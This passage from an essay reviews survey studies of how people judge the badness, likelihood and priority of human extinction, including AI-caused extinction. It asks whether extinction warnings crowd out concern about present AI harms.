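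Separate factors show that people answer the two sets of questions somewhat differently, but the two worries could still be psychologically linked, and a change in one could still affect the other.

Positive correlations are also consistent with crowding out. An anxious person might have 10 units of worry and a calm person 4, with each dividing them equally between extinction and present harms. The anxious person worries more about both, so the two worries are positively correlated across people. But if each person's total is fixed, worrying more about extinction means worrying less about present harms. Some of the correlation may also come from people who tend to choose high numbers whatever the question.

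### How bad people think extinction would be

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, studied judgments of extinction directly. In their first survey, 78 percent of 183 Americans said human extinction would be bad. Respondents also felt strongly that humanity needs to prevent it, averaging 6.0 on a seven-point scale.

The main experiments used a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit. Participants ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 percent of the world's population, and one that kills everyone. In the British control group, 83 percent ranked them in that order from best to worst. Schubert and colleagues then asked those participants whether the gap was greater between no catastrophe and 80 percent dead or between 80 percent dead and everyone dead. People who choose the second gap consider extinction uniquely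 bad, since only extinction rules out recovery.

Other groups considered different versions. In one, the catastrophe killed zebras; in another, it made people sterile instead of killing them. In a third, participants were reminded that humanity could have a long future if anyone survived. In a fourth, survivors' descendants would live in a world without war, crime or sadness. There were 1,251 British participants and 855 Americans.

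| Version | Found extinction uniquely bad, UK (%) | US (%) |
|---|---|---|
| People die (control) | 23 | 19 |
| Zebras die | 44 | 35 |
| People become sterile | 47 | 29 |
| People die, with a reminder of the long-term future | 50 | 39 |
| People die, with a utopia if anyone survives | 77 | 67 |

All the differences from the control group were statistically significant except the one for sterilization in the United States. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the victims, for whom they feel strongly, and overlook the long-term future unless something brings it to mind.

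The majority's answer is numerically sensible if only the deaths of people now alive count. Out of 8 billion people, a catastrophe that killed 80 percent would kill 6.4 billion, and killing everyone would add 1.6 billion. By that count, the gap between no catastrophe and 80 percent dead is four times the gap between 80 percent dead and everyone dead. Most participants left out the people who might have lived later.

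This omission can't explain the equal impact ratings, because a person who ignores the future should still think that 8 billion deaths are far worse than job loss. But it suggests that people who warn of extinction may be thinking of a lost future, while their readers think of a very large disaster. Of 28 people who had made reducing existential risk their most important cause, 24 found extinction uniquely bad without prompting.

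### Extinction prevention among other goals

*Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) examined how much priority people give to preventing extinction from any cause. When asked about this goal alone, 63 percent of 185 Americans agreed that it should be society's very highest priority. Another 251 Americans ranked it against seven other goals. On average it came sixth, behind health care, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of transportation and car crashes.

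The average doesn't show how divided people were about preventing extinction. Their ranks for it had a standard deviation of 2.73, whereas ranks assigned at random from 1 to 8 would have one of 2.29, so the answers must have clustered toward the two ends of the list. Many people seem to have put extinction near the top and many others near the bottom, with relatively few in the middle.

The median American in the first sample put the chance of extinction within a century at 5 percent but said the chance would have to be 30 percent before preventing extinction became the highest priority. In a Chinese sample of 143 people, the medians were 15 and 40 percent. Most participants in both countries thus thought extinction was too unlikely for preventing it to be the highest priority.

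If that were their real reason, persuading people to accept a lower threshold should raise the priority they give to extinction. Coleman and colleagues tested this with 1,000 Americans. They first asked half the participants how likely the death of everyone in a city of one million would have to be to make preventing it the highest priority. This group then set a lower threshold for the whole world, with a median of 9.5 percent, compared with 20 percent in the other group. All participants then weighed preventing extinction against health care, education, law and order, transportation and homelessness, on a scale from −3 (strongly favor the other issue) to +3 (strongly favor preventing extinction). The average was 0.64 in the group asked about the city and 0.54 in the other, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

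The 95 percent interval for that difference, calculated from the published test statistic, runs from about −0.07 to 0.27 points. The exercise therefore took little or no priority away from those five problems, even though it led more people to think extinction was likely enough to be the top priority. This is useful evidence on whether talk of extinction distracts from problems outside AI, but it is weak because participants answered a question about a hypothetical city, which may not have made them any more worried.

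In another experiment, 568 Americans either answered the questions right away or first spent 10 to 15 minutes learning to multiply the probability of a disaster by the harm it would do. Most of those who took the training could apply the method in practice problems. The training lowered the median estimate of the chance of extinction from 12 to 5 percent but did not change people's priorities.

Coleman and colleagues suggest that priorities may be relatively fixed, but their own control groups cast some doubt on this. The control group's average was +0.54 in the city experiment and −0.68 in the training experiment, a gap of 1.2 points on nearly the same question two months apart. The experiments had different participants, but they also differed in what came before the question. In the city experiment, participants had just considered a disaster that would kill everyone and had not yet said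 how likely they thought extinction was. People's priorities may depend on what they have just been thinking about, even if arguments about probability don't change them.

### Why some people reject the warning

In 2023 Rethink Priorities, a research organization, found that 59 percent of Americans agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction and 26 percent disagreed. For a follow-up, *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, it asked 1,101 more people for their reasons and classified the comments of the 342 who disagreed. A comment could give more than one reason. The most common, which 36 percent gave, was that other problems were more important, while 23 percent denied that AI would cause extinction and 22 percent said that AI was not a threat yet. Only 3 percent dismissed the idea as science fiction.

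These people mostly put other large dangers first, such as nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. That may be because the statement itself compares AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Several commenters objected to the comparison, including one who wrote, "It's not nuclear war bad". A person could reject the comparison and still want the government to reduce the risk. Rethink Priorities also cautions that people may not know their real reasons and may invent plausible ones when asked.

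These comments describe the reverse of the trade-off in the distraction hypothesis. Concern about the climate or war gave people a reason to resist the extinction warning. People whose priorities are already settled may be hard to distract from them.

### Three readings of the evidence

Perhaps people treat extinction as one more problem with AI. This would explain why people in the Clearer Thinking survey who worried more about one concern tended to worry more about all the others, and why superintelligence ranks near the bottom without standing apart from the rest. It would also explain the spillover in Hoes and Gilardi's Study 1. But it doesn't explain why respondents thought existential risks were so much less likely than present harms. It also doesn't fit the Rethink Priorities comments, in which people compared AI with nuclear war rather than with biased software. People seem to group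 extinction with different threats depending on what the question mentions.

Alternatively, people may believe in the danger without feeling it. Slovic (2007) argues in *If I Look at the Mass I Will Never Act* that reports of mass deaths are "dry statistics" that don't arouse emotion and so don't move people to act. That would explain how a person can see a one in 20 chance that everyone will die within a century and still rank preventing it below law and order. It would also fit the survey in *British public perception of existential risks* (Elsey and Moss, 2024), which asked 1,452 British adults to list the three most likely causes of human extinction in their own words. From the answers, Elsey and Moss estimated that 9 percent of the public would name AI. In an earlier YouGov poll that offered AI as an option, about 17 percent chose it. Elsey and Moss suggest that the idea may not occur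 to people until someone mentions it, or that they may fear looking silly.

However, participants in Schubert and colleagues' first survey felt strongly about preventing extinction, and those in the later experiments apparently overlooked the future because they felt so much for the victims. None of these studies measured how people feel about extinction by AI in particular, so this reading is plausible but almost untested.

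The third explanation is that people sensibly judge extinction to be grave but less likely than present harms. This accounts for the likelihood ratings, the commenters who wrote "not yet", and the 71 percent of Americans in Coleman and colleagues' first sample whose estimate was below their own threshold. It doesn't predict equal impact ratings, but the vagueness of the question can explain those without any flaw in judgment. Of the three, it best explains Hoes and Gilardi's data.

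The idea that people multiply the chance of extinction by the number of deaths explains their priorities less well. A 30 percent chance of extinction amounts to 2.4 billion expected deaths, which is a very high threshold for outranking health care. Lowering the threshold should also have changed people's priorities, but it didn't. People might still have good reasons for their priorities that don't depend on expected deaths. They may think they owe more to those who are suffering now, or doubt that spending would reduce the risk by much, even though 92 percent of Coleman and colleagues' first American sample thought humanity could do something about it.

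The estimates are also unreliable. Elsey and Moss cite an earlier survey in which the median American put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at about 15 percent, three times the 5 percent that Coleman and colleagues found for all causes. The samples and wording differed, but the chance of extinction from one cause can't exceed the chance from all of them. People who give such numbers may mean little more than "unlikely, but possible".

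These readings have different implications for whether extinction warnings crowd out concern about present harms. If people believe extinction is possible but don't feel worried about it, a warning may raise their estimate of the risk without making them more worried, and their concern about present harms would be protected only as long as the danger stayed abstract. If they have judged extinction unlikely, stronger evidence could make them worry more, and only then could an experiment test whether that worry reduces their other worries.
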